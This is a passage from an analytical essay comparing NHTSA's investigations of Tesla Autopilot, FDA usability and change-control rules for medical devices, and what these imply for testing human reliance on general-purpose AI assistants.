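American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, under the driver's supervision. In January 2017, NHTSA closed an early inquiry into Autopilot without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla monitored drivers' hands and had added a "strike out" rule that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored warnings.

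A later investigation reached a different conclusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because, for example, there was too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in front of it, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.
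- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found that its ease of use and greater control of the car encouraged more confidence, while its checks on the driver were weak. This mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Euro NCAP's formula penalises the same imbalance before any crashes occur.

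The crash data can't provide a value for *o*, because nobody counted how often drivers noticed a mistake and corrected it. The regulator judged the design inadequate without that number, based on a pattern of similar crashes, evidence that attentive drivers could have responded, and a comparison with competing designs.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot in the United States under recall 23V-838. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, all to software:

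1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull instead of a double one. With this setting, an accidental steering movement turned off the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slowed noticeably.
2. The car checked attention more strictly near traffic controls away from highways.
3. It monitored drivers more closely just after they started Autopilot.
4. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
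5. Warnings on two models became larger and moved higher on the screen.

Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether these changes worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. All three types of crash had occurred again. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator's engineers found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the recall. The first change was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while driving.

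Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since the crash rate may still have fallen. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the distance driven with and without the remedy, weekly counts of warnings, and any prediction of how many crashes the changes would prevent. It also asked how Tesla had validated the design, including any evaluations with human participants. A company with a reliance requirement would have had most of these answers before it released the update.

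NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. That figure measures how many cars have the software, not whether their drivers pay more attention.

NHTSA (2026) has also upgraded a separate inquiry into how well Teslas detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in crashes where Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced system was reportedly on. The records are redacted, and a system can be on during a crash without having caused it.

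### Usability engineering for medical devices

Medical-device makers have to consider how people will use a product well before the final test. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out the process, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises it. For the triage assistant, the main steps would look like this:

1. **Describe the use.** The company records who will use the assistant, for which patients and in what surroundings. For example, nurses of varying experience read referral letters in a busy office with frequent phone calls.
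2. **Identify use errors and hazards.** A nurse might accept a "routine" label on an urgent letter, and the patient's treatment would then start too late.
3. **Write hazard-related use scenarios.** Each one sets out the tasks in order and how severe the harm could be. In one scenario, the worrying symptom is in the last line and the nurse sees the label first.
4. **Select scenarios for the final evaluation.** The company can test all of them or choose according to the severity of the harm.
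5. **Design and evaluate repeatedly.** Small "formative" tests during development show what to change.
6. **Run the "summative" evaluation.** Representative users work through the selected scenarios with the final interface or an equivalent one. The company analyses each use error and decides whether it can reduce the risk further.

The standard distinguishes use errors from abnormal use, which is a deliberate violation that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably prevent through the interface. A nurse who accepts a wrong label because she is busy hasn't committed a deliberate violation, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the case as misuse.

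The case may not count as a use error. The standard defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected, but it excludes unexpected results caused by a malfunction. A company could argue that the wrong label was the device's fault and test its interface only with correct labels. Such a test might show that nurses can find every button yet miss the assistant's most dangerous failure, so the company should include wrong labels in its test scenarios.

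In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks device makers to test every critical task, one where a mistake could cause serious harm. It recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct group of users, based on research into how many people it takes to reveal most usability problems. The FDA sets no maximum error rate, but the maker has to explain why each serious mistake happened and whether a better design could prevent it.

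This is a good way to find problems but not to measure *o*. Suppose 15 nurses each see one wrong label, and nurses generally accept 10% of such labels. There is a 79% chance that at least one nurse will accept a wrong label, which would give the company a case to investigate. But if all 15 reject theirs, the company can be 95% confident only that *o* is below about 18%. The company would need the larger samples described earlier to support a limit of 10%.

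### Automation bias, monitoring and change plans at the FDA

American law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users have little time to consider other information.

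The FDA relaxed part of the guidance in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible where the software would otherwise have to invent bad alternatives, but a single recommendation also gives users less reason to stop and compare.

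The exemption depends on what the maker intends and what the software makes possible. The maker doesn't have to show that professionals actually review the basis for its recommendations. In the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, most people never clicked a source link. Doctors may be more careful, but a maker can only find out by watching them use the software.

The FDA sets a more demanding test for certain software that helps doctors find or diagnose disease in medical images. Its rules call for evidence that doctors read the images better with the software. In a typical study, radiologists read the same type of scan with and without it. Suppose they find 80 of 100 cancers alone and the software flags 90 of the same 100. If they still find only 80 with its help, perhaps because they dismiss its correct alarms, the study shows no improvement in detection. Under-reliance and over-reliance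 can both lower measured performance, although the overall result may not show which one was responsible.

After release, US medical device manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. The regulations explicitly include events that result from user error, so a manufacturer must still report a death or serious injury if the hospital concludes that the nurse should have checked.

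Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 also recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure that performance, and its questions covered how clinicians interact with AI. The agency evidently had no settled method then for monitoring reliance in hospitals.

The FDA can also approve some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the agency's guidance for AI-enabled software describes three parts:

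- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the risks will be reduced.

If an update stays within the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission. The triage company might get approval to retrain its model on letters from new hospitals, as long as accuracy stays above an agreed level. A change to the device's intended use would fall outside such a plan.

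A plan based only on accuracy could still allow the kind of update that left lawyers with five times as many undetected errors. To prevent this, the company could have the plan's acceptance criteria limit new errors and require the reliance test to be repeated whenever errors appear in new places.

### How the two sectors differ

| | Driver assistance | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **What tests measure** | How the car responds to an inattentive driver | Whether representative users complete critical tasks and, for some imaging software, whether readers perform better |
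| **Who pays** | Carmakers for approval tests; Euro NCAP's members or carmakers for grades; taxpayers for US defect investigations | The device maker, including for user tests |
| **What triggers correction** | An injury or airbag deployment under the UN rules; evidence of a safety defect in the US | Evidence of a serious risk, including from reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| **Whether under-reliance counts** | Hardly | Partly, mainly where a test compares results with and without the device |

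The tests measure different things for a practical reason. A carmaker can't let members of the public miss real hazards at 120 km/h, although it could use a simulator or a closed track. The triage company can test people's decisions on old letters without harming anyone, so it has less excuse for testing only the interface.

When the maker pays for testing, the cost falls on the company that profits from the product, but that company also controls the evidence. Regulators and testers respond with audits and spot checks. The Tesla inquiry used independent engineers who had no commercial interest in a passing result, but it began only after people had died, and it needed data that Tesla held.

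Car regulators give little weight to under-reliance because they accept driving without assistance as the normal alternative. In medicine, by contrast, a clinician who ignores a correct alarm may leave a disease untreated. False alarms in cars can still teach drivers to distrust a useful system, but regulators mainly look for crashes. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, closed an inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard" and added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed. That assessment would not include drivers who stopped using the feature because of the sudden slowing.

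### What carries over to general-purpose assistants

A person may ask a general-purpose assistant for a recipe, a contract clause and the dose of a medicine. Device regulation starts from a product's intended use, and the assistant's vendor can say that medical advice isn't one. Tesla likewise said that drivers had to supervise Autopilot, but the regulator still treated inattention as foreseeable and found the controls insufficient. Foreseeable use is the better standard for assistants too. If a vendor's own usage data shows that many people ask about medicines, the vendor should test what they do with the answers, even if it has a disclaimer.

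The vendor can't test every use, but it can write a separate use description for each of the few most common or most dangerous ones. Testing five uses with 50 participants each would take 250 people, which a large vendor can afford for a major release. Each use would have its own seeded errors and limits on *o* and *u*. Other uses would remain untested, and a vendor that publishes its results should say which uses they cover.

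Vendors of AI assistants can build in safeguards for untrained users, as carmakers already do. Drivers have a licence, but most have had no training in the assistance system they use. Because they may not read the instructions either, Regulation No. 171 requires safeguards in the car itself. Vendors can't copy the carmakers' method directly, though. A camera can detect whether a driver is watching the road, but a chatbot's user has no equivalent place to look. Opening a source is the closest thing, but in the Theta experiment some people who opened a source still accepted wrong answers.

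Euro NCAP's formula would suit agents particularly well. A tester could give an agent one score for capability and another for how well people supervise it, and count only the lower one. If the supervision score were the percentage of planted dangerous commands that users catch, the result from Claude Code's testers would cap the agent's score at about 14 out of 100, however capable it was. Claude Code's automated check would earn points separately, as a safety backup. The vendor would then gain more from improving supervision than from making the model more capable.

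The naming rule can also be applied to AI products, though this would be awkward for the industry. Some AI products are called "Copilot", and a car system with that name would probably get no points for it.

Incident reporting is much harder to copy for AI assistants. When a collision sets off an airbag, the carmaker may get the data within minutes. If somebody takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, the doctor who treats them may never hear about the chatbot. A vendor that waits for reports will therefore miss most of the harm, so seeded errors and audits matter more for assistants than for cars.

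Change plans need a different form for general-purpose models because nobody can list every way a new model will differ from the old one. The vendor could instead commit to run fixed tests for the uses it has described, with limits on new errors and on *o* and *u*, and to keep the old version available if an update fails. Business customers could write these commitments into their contracts without waiting for a regulator to require them.
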